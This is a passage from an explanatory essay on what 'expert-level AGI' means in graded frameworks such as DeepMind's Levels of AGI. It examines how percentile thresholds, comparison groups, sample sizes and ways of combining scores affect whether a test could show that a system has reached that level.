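# Expert-level AGI: what the threshold requires and whether a test could show that it has been reached

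## What graded frameworks mean by expert-level AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, rather than one job such as playing chess or translating text. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined the phrase in 2001, and Ben Goertzel made it the title of a book.

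Researchers and companies have often treated AGI as a threshold that a system either has or has not reached. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote such a threshold into a contract. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reported that, under the version they agreed on 28 October 2025, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and an expert panel would have to verify the declaration. It is unclear how the panel would decide, because researchers have never agreed on one definition of AGI.

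*Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), reviews nine proposed definitions of AGI and finds fault with each. The Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone, mostly shows how easy people are to fool. John Searle's "strong AI" depends on the machine having a mind, and scientists have no agreed method for detecting one. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves out abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence, and seems to require that a system be deployed before it counts. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGIs because they could discuss and attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth matters, but reply that a model that can't write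 code or do mathematics reliably is not yet good enough at those tasks.

These disputes involve two separate questions: how many kinds of task a system must cover, and how well it must do them. A yes-or-no verdict obscures which question people are arguing about. Morris and colleagues therefore borrowed the idea of grading from the car industry, whose standard levels of driving automation let regulators discuss partly automated vehicles without first agreeing on what a "self-driving car" is.

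### The Levels of AGI

Six principles underlie the ladder. In the paper's order, a definition of AGI should:

1. Judge a system by what it can do and ignore how it does it, so that neither human-like thinking nor consciousness is a condition.
2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones, metacognition being knowledge and control of one's own thinking.
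4. Count the potential to do a task, since deployment brings in legal and social obstacles that have nothing to do with ability.
5. Rely on tasks that people value in real life, even where other tasks would be easier to score.
6. Describe stages on the path to AGI, each with its own benchmarks and risks, instead of one endpoint.

In this scheme, performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks over which it reaches a given standard. Performance has five levels above "No AI", and generality is either narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills.

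| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems (as rated in 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | People working through software, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, toxicity detectors | None |
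| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly (spelling and grammar), Imagen and DALL-E 2 (images) | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structure), Stockfish (chess) | None; such a system would be artificial superintelligence |

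The ratings date from 2023, so they do not show how 2026 systems would rate. Earlier versions of the paper called Level 4 "Virtuoso", and some later work still uses that name.

From Level 2 (Competent) upwards, a system's performance on a task is compared only with that of "skilled adults", meaning adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues give the example of English writing, where the comparison group includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. Level 1 (Emerging) uses a much weaker comparison, the unskilled human. To move from Emerging to Competent, a system therefore has to meet a percentile and is also compared with more skilled people.

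A system's overall rating is also the highest level it meets on most tasks. Morris and colleagues estimated that the chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at mathematics and questions of fact. They rated the systems Emerging AGI overall because most tasks fell into the weaker group. They would like developers to publish the full range of levels in each model's documentation, since a single label doesn't show how performance varies between tasks.

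According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to classify AI agents, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the two columns, narrow and general, arguing that generality is a matter of degree. They propose five steps: one specialty, a family of related tasks, several different domains, the majority of human cognitive domains, and all of them. The objection is especially strong at the Expert level, where a system could perform at the 90th percentile in law, medicine and programming but poorly elsewhere. Such a system would be too versatile for the narrow column but would not qualify for the general one. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) addresses the same problem by adding a middle column, "Broad", to the DeepMind table.

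### The wording of Level 3

The row and column together define an Expert AGI as a system that performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills. Because the standard applies to most tasks, an Expert AGI may fall short of Expert on a few, and it may be Exceptional or Superhuman on others.

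Morris and colleagues name no ability that belongs only to the Expert level. They say that any AGI benchmark, whatever level it tests, should cover language, mathematical and logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity, learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Expert differs from Competent in how well a system must perform. For example, a Competent system must write at least as well as the median literate and fluent adult, while an Expert system must write as well as the best tenth of them. A general system should already be creative and learn for itself at lower levels, though less well, so Expert AGI is not the stage at which these abilities first appear.

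None of the nine older definitions matches the Expert level either. Morris and colleagues place the definitions of Legg, Murray Shanahan and Mustafa Suleyman at Competent, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at Emerging, and OpenAI's at Exceptional. Somebody who announces "expert-level AGI" is therefore claiming more than most people have meant by AGI, but less than OpenAI's charter describes.

Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks make up the "wide range" or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people are uneven too and nobody denies them general intelligence. They offer no benchmark, although Burnell and others at Google DeepMind have since proposed a measuring protocol that chooses its comparison group differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores rival definitions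 on how well they could settle a claim about AGI, gives the ladder high marks for making generality part of the definition from the outset. It gives only partial marks for testability, because Morris and colleagues list requirements for future tests without supplying one. It also points out that no institution has a procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

Morris and colleagues explain only one Expert rating at length, and it shows how easily a system can be compared with the wrong group of people. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert Narrow AI because its pictures were of higher quality than most people can draw, and they withheld the Exceptional rating because it produced hands with the wrong number of fingers and illegible text. But most people are not skilled illustrators. The paper's own rule calls for a comparison with adults who can draw, and the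 paper does not show that DALL-E 2 reaches the 90th percentile of that group. Morris and colleagues add that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that bring out its best work, and they conclude that benchmarks should approximate performance in ordinary use. This is hard to reconcile with their principle that potential is enough, and anybody who wants to certify an Expert AGI will have to choose between the best a system can do and what its users usually get.

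### Learning and self-knowledge as prerequisites

Morris and colleagues argue that physical skill widens a system's range but isn't required for AGI. They do call metacognition a key prerequisite of generality. The abilities they have in mind are learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and modelling what other people think and want (which psychologists call theory of mind).

The argument for requiring learning is that developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every use people will find for it. A system that cannot pick up unfamiliar tasks is limited to the ones its developers foresaw, however many there are. Burnell and colleagues define learning broadly, as acquiring knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction. Morris and colleagues add that a learner must be able to choose a suitable strategy for the task. They also expect learning to speed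 up progress to the next level, because a system that can acquire skills does not have to wait for its developers to supply them.

A system that works across many fields will meet questions it cannot answer, and it needs enough self-knowledge to recognise them. Part of this ability is calibration, the agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a system answers 95 out of 100 medical questions correctly but sounds equally sure of all of them, a doctor who relies on it has to check every answer to find the five wrong ones, and much of the benefit is lost. Morris and colleagues make the point in terms of alignment, which means keeping a system's behaviour in line with what people want from it. They argue that the system should know the limits of its abilities and turn to a person when it reaches them.

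The argument for learning is stronger than the argument for help-seeking. A system that cannot learn is less general because there are tasks it can never take on. An overconfident system could still cover an enormous range of tasks, but it would be less dependable, perform worse and carry more risk. Help-seeking therefore looks more like a condition for using a general system safely than a condition for generality.

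A second difficulty is that Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities prerequisites in their list of principles, but later leave open whether a system must always pass metacognitive tasks to reach a given level of generality. A system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at everything it was trained for, but cannot learn a new trade, would not be an Expert AGI (Level 3) if such tasks are compulsory, though it might be if they are only some tasks among many.

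### Expert performance and "AI as an Expert"

Morris and colleagues also use the word "expert" on a second scale, separate from their levels of performance. This scale has six levels of autonomy, which describe how people and an AI system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A human does everything | None needed |
| 1: AI as a Tool | A human controls the task and automates mundane parts of it | Competent Narrow AI |
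| 2: AI as a Consultant | The AI has a substantive role, but only when a human calls on it | Expert Narrow AI; Emerging AGI |
| 3: AI as a Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Expert Narrow AI; Competent AGI |
| 4: AI as an Expert | The AI drives the interaction; a human gives guidance and feedback or does subtasks | Expert AGI |
| 5: AI as an Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI; artificial superintelligence |

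Expert AGI (performance Level 3) describes how well a system performs, while "AI as an Expert" (autonomy Level 4) describes who is in charge of a piece of work. Morris and colleagues use "unlocking" to mean that Level 3 performance probably makes the Level 4 arrangement workable, without making it compulsory. A hospital with an Expert AGI could still use it as a consultant that gives advice only when a doctor asks. Morris and colleagues compare this choice to driving. Even when fully automated cars are common, people will sometimes drive manually to teach a learner, to take a driving test or for pleasure.

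A machine may also act as the expert in a laboratory without being anywhere near Expert AGI. Morris and colleagues think an Exceptional narrow system could already take the expert's role within its own field, and their example is the use of AI in protein-folding research. *Defining AI Agents* reports a stronger claim from Feng and colleagues (2025), that a designer can set a system's autonomy independently of its capability. They conclude that capability benchmarks cannot measure autonomy and that evaluators should look instead at how much involvement a system requests from its user.

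Morris and colleagues attach risks to both scales. At the Expert level of performance they expect structural risks, chiefly economic disruption and job displacement, as machines become able to substitute for human labour in more and more industries. Their list for "AI as an Expert" also includes mass labour displacement, as well as a society-wide loss of purpose and a decline in people's sense of being exceptional. They associate most of the existential risks with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. They expect incorrect execution of tasks, a risk with Emerging and Competent systems, to become less of a danger at Level 3.

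These are forecasts, and the paper gives no data for them. The one about errors also needs qualifying, because the total harm depends on how many tasks people hand over and how carefully they check the results, as well as on the error rate. A system at the 90th percentile makes fewer mistakes per task than one at the median, but good performance encourages people to hand over more and check less.

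### What other ladders ask for

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks used "expert" quite differently and argued that current language models already meet the standard. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers. The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier consists of gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

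The expert tier sets very different standards for different abilities. In mathematics it requires the standard of an olympiad gold medal, which few people who study the subject reach. In creative and practical reasoning it requires only competence. Chen and colleagues do not define competence as a percentile, but on the DeepMind ladder "competent" means the median skilled adult, well below Expert (Level 3). A system with brilliant mathematics and middling creative work could therefore pass their expert tier and fail Level 3. The reverse is also possible, because a system could outperform nine in ten mathematically skilled adults and still not win a gold medal. Johnson's summary of the tier does not mention learning new skills or knowing when to ask for help.

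Their different purposes explain some of this. Morris and colleagues want to grade systems, while Chen and colleagues want to know whether general intelligence is present at all. Chen and colleagues treat the tiers as accumulating evidence of the kind we use to judge other people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". Neither group, however, counts autonomy as part of general intelligence.

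*How Far Are We From AGI*, a survey by Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024; a different Feng), draws on the six DeepMind principles to define three levels of AGI, none of which is an expert level. Embryonic AGI matches or beats people on particular benchmark tasks, and Feng and colleagues place the systems of the time at this level. Superhuman AGI can fully replace people in real-world tasks, working more accurately, quickly and reliably than they do and without human intervention. Ultimate AGI can improve itself without any human involvement, but Feng and colleagues concede that it may be unattainable.

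A system that outperforms nine in ten professionals but still needs a supervisor doesn't clearly fit any level on this ladder. It is well past Embryonic but falls short of Superhuman, because Feng and colleagues make autonomy and readiness for deployment part of the level, whereas Morris and colleagues keep both separate from capability. The ladders also differ on when learning should appear. In the survey's table of criteria, continuous improvement through self-learning is required only for Ultimate AGI, although Superhuman AGI should already adapt to novel situations. The survey is inconsistent about creativity, which is a possible trait of Superhuman systems in the text but is reserved for Ultimate ones in the table.

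Zhang and colleagues stay much closer to the DeepMind wording. Their target is a "specialized generalist", a system with at least one expert-level specialty and a general ability no worse than an unskilled person's. The version they call Expert SGI reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults in about 90% of tasks, while its general abilities lie between the 50th and the 90th percentile. Expert AGI comes one stage later, at or above the 90th percentile across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are less careful about the comparison group, and in places they write of surpassing 90% of "human experts" as if experts and skilled adults were the same people. An adult who writes fluent English has the skill of writing without being an expert writer, and outperforming 90% of novelists is far harder than outperforming 90% of fluent adults.

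Some researchers don't use levels. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a single standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures how close a system comes to it as a percentage across ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A *Science* article co-written by Umang Bhatt of the University of Cambridge goes further and rejects the idea of a single scale towards human-level or superhuman intelligence. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing test*, the article proposes asking instead whether a system has the right profile of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role.

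*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AGI, disagrees most sharply with the idea of an expert level. It argues that a system at the level of a well-educated adult can be generally intelligent without PhD-level mathematics or expert medical diagnosis, because deep expertise matters for superhuman AI but is not part of generality. Morris and colleagues could accept most of this, since they also place many ordinary definitions of AGI at the Competent level. On either view, a system can be an AGI without reaching Level 3 (Expert).

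## Measuring a system against the 90th percentile

Anyone who claims that a system has reached Level 3 (Expert) has to place it in a distribution of human scores. That takes five steps:

1. Choose the tasks.
2. Choose the people to compare the system with.
3. Collect those people's scores on the same tasks.
4. Work out what share of them the system outperforms.
5. Combine the results into one rating.

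Morris and colleagues specify skilled adults for the second step and set the threshold for the fourth at the 90th percentile. They leave the choice of tasks open, and their rule for combining results is loose. Different choices at any of these steps can raise or lower a system's level without any change to the system.

### DeepMind's 2026 protocol

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a procedure for the first four steps. They drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to list the abilities that let people cope with a complex and changing world, and sorted them into ten faculties. The last two faculties in the table are composites, which use several of the others together.

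| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text, from detecting edges to understanding a scene |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, code and actions, including control of a computer or a body |
| Attention | Staying focused on what matters, while still noticing unexpected changes |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from instruction, practice, rewards or watching others |
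| Memory | Keeping track of facts, events, skills and planned actions, and discarding outdated information |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions from premises and evidence |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back unhelpful responses and switching between ways of thinking |
| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions to problems in a particular domain |
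| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

This list of ten faculties doesn't quite match the Levels of AGI. Generation includes motor control, whereas Morris and colleagues do not require physical skill. Levels of AGI lists creativity among the things to test, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out because they doubt that anyone can isolate it and score it objectively. They also leave out speed, which depends partly on hardware, although they want testers to record it for every faculty.

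Burnell and colleagues present the ten faculties as a hypothesis. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any one to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They concede that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to practical work.

They require each task to target a specific ability, so that a failure points to a specific weakness. Testers should keep the test items private, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, because AI systems sometimes fail such tasks, and others should test the limits of human ability. The format should vary, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score.

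For the human baseline, Burnell and colleagues want a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States. Participants should get the same instructions, response format and tools as the system. Tools are difficult to handle fairly. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches instead of what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because users get the whole system. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent.

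Morris and colleagues discuss the same problem in choosing which humans to compare a system with. They argue that a driver without any modern safety aids is a poor comparison for a self-driving car, because the realistic alternative to the car is a driver who has them.

Once testers have both sets of scores, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. For this they need one overall score per faculty for every person and system, and the simplest way to get it is to pool the scores from the separate tasks. Burnell and colleagues think item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability while allowing for the difficulty of each question, could be more reliable. The result is a cognitive profile, which shows the system's position in the human distribution for each of the ten faculties instead of a single level.

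Burnell and colleagues describe three hypothetical profiles, none of which corresponds to the Expert level. A system below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties will probably struggle in some real-world settings. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on every faculty. Even for a system at the 99th percentile on all ten, they would want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. The paper does not score a real system.

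One obstacle is a lack of suitable tests. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google DeepMind therefore ran a competition with Kaggle, a data science contest platform, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Burnell and colleagues invited entrants to build evaluations for those four faculties and for executive functions. Prizes totalled $200,000, and results were promised for 1 June. In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), one entrant describes an "Optimizer Benchmark" for the executive functions track. The entrant explains that general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether a model is solving a new problem or recognising one it has seen before.

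Entries like this supply tasks. Before a task can count toward a rating, somebody still has to audit it and give it to a representative sample of adults, which is likely to be slower and more expensive than running it on a set of models.

### Which adults to compare with

The protocol compares systems with adults in general, while the Levels of AGI compare them with adults who have the relevant skill. These two groups are nearly the same for a common skill such as reading, but for a rare skill the two comparisons give very different results.

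Suppose that only 5% of adults can program. The median programmer is then at the 97.5th percentile of all adults, and a programmer at the 90th percentile of programmers, the Expert threshold, is at the 99.5th. A system at the 99th percentile of all adults is only at the 80th percentile of programmers, because the top 1% of adults make up a fifth of all programmers.

More generally, if a fraction *s* of adults has a skill, someone who outperforms a fraction *p* of those skilled adults outperforms a fraction 1 − *s*(1 − *p*) of all adults. The table applies this formula to several values of *s*.

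| Share of adults with the skill | Median skilled adult, ranked among all adults | Expert threshold, ranked among all adults | 99th percentile of all adults, ranked among skilled adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50th | 90th | 99th |
| 50% | 75th | 95th | 98th |
| 10% | 95th | 99th | 90th |
| 5% | 97.5th | 99.5th | 80th |
| 1% | 99.5th | 99.9th | Level with the weakest |

A system at the 99th percentile of the general population can still fall short of Expert, but only if fewer than 10% of adults have the skill. Even the strongest profile in the 2026 protocol therefore doesn't guarantee Level 3 performance in programming, law or medicine. Limiting the sample to adults who finished secondary school helps a little, because more of them have specialist skills, but it doesn't remove the problem.

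Pooling tasks into faculties creates another gap. Burnell and colleagues include coding, legal, financial and medical knowledge under memory, and few people know much about all four. If a test covered ten specialist fields and everyone scored 90 in their own field and 20 in the other nine, each person would average 27. A system that scored 40 in every field would rank above everyone in the sample for that faculty, yet score 50 points below each specialist in their own field.

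A comparison with skilled adults still depends on who counts as skilled. Suppose that 5% of adults can write a working program, but only 1% program for a living, and that the professionals are all better than the amateurs. A system at the 90th percentile of everyone who can program is at the threshold of the top 0.5% of adults, which is the level of the median professional. The system is therefore Expert if the comparison group includes amateurs, but only Competent if it is limited to professionals.

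The right comparison group depends on the claim. Burnell and colleagues ask how close AI systems are to the range of human abilities, and a general sample suits that question. Testing whether a system could take over skilled work requires a sample of people who do that work.

### How exact a measured rank can be

A percentile estimated from a small sample is imprecise. Suppose a system outperforms 90 out of 100 skilled adults. The standard error of that 90% is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100, which is 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly the 84th to the 96th percentile. The system could therefore be clearly below the Expert threshold or more than halfway from Expert to Exceptional.

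Reducing the margin to 2 points either way takes about 860 people with the skill in question, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 3,500. If only 5% of adults can program, a tester who recruits from the general population must screen around 17,000 of them to find 860 programmers. Recruiting programmers directly is cheaper, but volunteers from one company or website may be better or worse than programmers as a whole, and a larger sample doesn't correct that.

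The problem gets worse at higher percentiles. A system at the 97th percentile has about a one in twenty chance of outperforming all 100 people in a random sample, so beating everyone in the sample is only weak evidence that a system has reached the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, which would be a stronger test, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

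Besides sampling error, Burnell and colleagues warn about poorly written or repetitive tasks, tests that measure something other than the intended faculty, and randomness in the systems. An AI system can give very different results when it repeats the same task, especially a long one, so testers have to run it several times as well as recruit enough people. They also have to decide whether to report its average result or its best one.

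### How few people would pass

On any single task, one skilled adult in ten is at or above the 90th percentile. An Expert AGI has to perform that well on most tasks, and very few people could do the same.

If everyone has ten skills to some degree, and being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at another, the chance of being in the top tenth on exactly *k* of them is C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* skills out of ten. The chance of being in the top tenth on six or more is the sum of the results for *k* = 6 to 10, which is 0.000147, or about 1 person in 6,800.

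Real skills are correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists base their concept of general intelligence, or *g*, on this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" mostly without referring to the literature on human testing, which already defines it. Correlation concentrates the top scores in fewer people. If the ten skills were perfectly correlated, the same people would be in the top tenth for every skill, and 1 person in 10 would pass.

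The middle column below assumes that each pair of skills has a correlation of 0.5 and that scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The 0.5 is illustrative and is not an estimate for any real set of skills.

| In the top tenth on | Independent skills | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6 of 10 | 1 in 6,800 | About 1 in 28 | 1 in 10 |
| At least 9 of 10 | 1 in 110 million | About 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 |
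| All 10 | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 600 | 1 in 10 |

If the skills are even moderately correlated, a few pupils in a large school might meet a standard that would otherwise be almost impossible. But the calculation assumes that everybody has all ten skills, whereas the ladder's comparison groups could include programmers, lawyers, accountants and translators. Most people have few of these specialist skills, so someone in the top tenth of practitioners in six professions would be extraordinary. Level 3 is based on many different people's best work, and a system could miss it while being more capable overall than any individual.

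Because human skills are correlated, testers can also estimate one of a person's abilities from another, but they can't safely do this with AI. A person who does very well in mathematics probably has at least an average memory. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives GPT-5 full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper does cite 2024 research which found that many AI capabilities rise together with the computing power used in training, but that relationship is too loose to replace a direct test of each ability.

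### Combining the results

The ladder's "most tasks" rule could mean a simple majority or a much larger share. Morris and colleagues say that a system can count as having a level "for practical purposes" once it passes the majority of a benchmark at that level, including new tasks that the testers add. But they also expect the required share to be very high, and they mention 90% as an example without adopting it.

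These standards can give different ratings. Suppose a system performs at the Expert level on 60% of tasks and at the Competent level on the other 40%. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means a simple majority, but a Competent AGI if the standard requires 90% of tasks. Morris and colleagues also say that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, one only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. On a strict reading, a system could pass 95% of a benchmark and still lose its rating because it failed a few ordinary tasks.

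Another weakness of counting tasks is that the result depends on how the benchmark's designers divide them. If a benchmark contains sixty programming tasks and forty others, a system can pass most of it by programming well. Splitting one large task into ten small ones also changes how many tasks make a majority. Grouping tasks by ability and weighting each ability equally avoids this, but then the designers have to agree on a list of abilities.

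A stricter approach is to set a minimum for every ability, so that excellent reasoning cannot make up for poor memory. The stronger profiles in the 2026 protocol do this by requiring a given percentile on all ten faculties. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) builds a scale on the same idea. For each family of tasks, such as reasoning or memory, it uses the system's score on whichever set of tests it does worst on. To reach a level, the system must meet that level's threshold in every family, and must still do so when testers make controlled changes to the tasks. The paper is theoretical and contains no data on real systems.

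A minimum has a clear advantage when a weakness would undermine everything else, as a complete inability to retain information might. But it could fail an excellent lawyer with a poor sense of direction, and it is sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a system's true rank is exactly the 90th percentile on all ten faculties, and testers compare it with 100 people on each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it measures at the 90th percentile or higher on all ten is only about half a percent. Testers would need to allow a margin of error, or the rule would fail almost every system that only just deserved to pass.

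*A Definition of AGI* scores a system on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and adds the scores for a total out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues took the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that researchers developed from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
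| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the table is not a guide to the models of late 2026.

These scores are points for tasks completed, not percentiles, so GPT-5's total of 57 doesn't mean that it outperforms 57% of people, and it can't be converted into a DeepMind level. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks that a well-educated adult should be able to do, and anyone can assess a system on them by hand, using the best tests available. This makes the definition harder to train for than a fixed set of questions, but they acknowledge that it also means two graders could arrive at different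 totals. They add that 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, which is more than a college degree implies.

The same scores give quite different results under the other rules. The next table shows the highest share of the available points that each model reaches on six, nine or all ten of the abilities.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all ten abilities | 27% | 57% |
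| Score reached on at least 6 of 10 | 20% | 40% |
| Score reached on at least 9 of 10 | 0% | 30% |
| Score reached on all 10 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI when its scores are added together, and its total is double GPT-4's. Both models score zero when only the lowest score counts, so that measure doesn't reflect the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The sum is more useful for recording progress, and the minimum for showing what is still missing.

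The main objection to the sum is that strengths cancel out weaknesses. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Brett Reynolds points out that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on long-term memory storage still earns 9 points for its speed. He doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, and that this form of amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the full profile along with the total. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

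*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers a compromise between the sum and the minimum. It uses generalised means, which raise each score to a power *p*, average the results, and raise that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. Lower values of *p* give more weight to the weakest abilities. GPT-5 gets 49% at *p* = 0.5, and zero when *p* is zero (defined as the geometric mean) or below, because it scores zero on memory storage. The coherence measure averages over a range of powers, which gives GPT-5 about 24%. Choosing that range still requires a judgement about how far strengths may offset weaknesses.

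For Level 3, requiring Expert performance on a large share of tasks and a lower minimum level in every ability seems closest to what Morris and colleagues intend. For example, a system might need to be Expert on 90% of tasks and at least Competent in every ability. It could then have uneven strengths, as people do, but it would fail if it had no memory at all. Both thresholds are open to argument, and the testers should set them before seeing any results.

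### Generality in degrees

All of these rules classify a system as either general or not. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the DeepMind ladder a valuable starting point but object to this binary classification, because people who want to forecast a system's effects need to know how general it is. They instead grade generality in five steps, G.1 to G.5, and rate four systems.

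| Degree | Range of tasks | Systems they rate |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None of the four |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None of the four |

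The system that excels only in law, medicine and programming fits neither DeepMind column, but it is G.3 on this scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also connect the degrees to regulation. A specialised agent can cause serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to disrupt many sectors at once, so rules for that field may be enough. A more general agent can spread risks from one sector to another, and people may use it in ways that nobody anticipated.

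The degrees are still coarse. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both G.3, although Claude can also control a computer and carry out longer sequences of actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record some of that difference on separate scales for autonomy, effect on the environment and complexity of goals, but none of these measures how many more domains one system covers. G.4 also depends on a "majority" of domains, which again raises the problem of how to divide and count them.

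Their scale also does not measure performance against people. It requires an agent to operate "successfully", which could mean at the level of a beginner or of a leading professional. The degrees are therefore most useful alongside the DeepMind levels, with a separate degree of generality for each level of performance. A system could be Expert at G.3 and Competent at G.4, meaning it outperforms nine in ten skilled adults in several domains and matches the median in most domains. Under the DeepMind rule, it would be a Competent AGI, and that label alone would not show that it already worked at the Expert level in some domains.

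## Learning from experience

A professional's work keeps changing, so an Expert AGI has to learn new skills as well as use the ones it has. Tax rules, drug guidelines and programming libraries change after a developer finishes training a model. Much of what a professional needs to know was never public, such as which supplier delivers late or why a company's old software fails on the last day of the month. If a tenth of the facts behind a job went out of date each year, a system that learned nothing after release would have 73% of them right after three years, while its human competitors would have kept up. Such a system could reach the 90th percentile on the day of a test and later drop below it, even though the system itself had not changed.

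Practice helps people become experts, but it isn't enough on its own. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that experience produces trustworthy judgement only when the environment has regular patterns and people get good feedback on their decisions. Firefighters and nurses often have both, while stock pickers usually don't. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled earlier studies and found that deliberate practice, meaning practice aimed at improvement, explained 26% of the differences in people's performance in games but less than 1% in professions. The paper suggests that deliberate practice may be harder to define in professional work.

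An experienced doctor recognises common cases quickly, notices when a case doesn't fit, and remembers which of her own shortcuts have failed. To match her, a system has to retain what it learns from one case and apply it to later, slightly different cases.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

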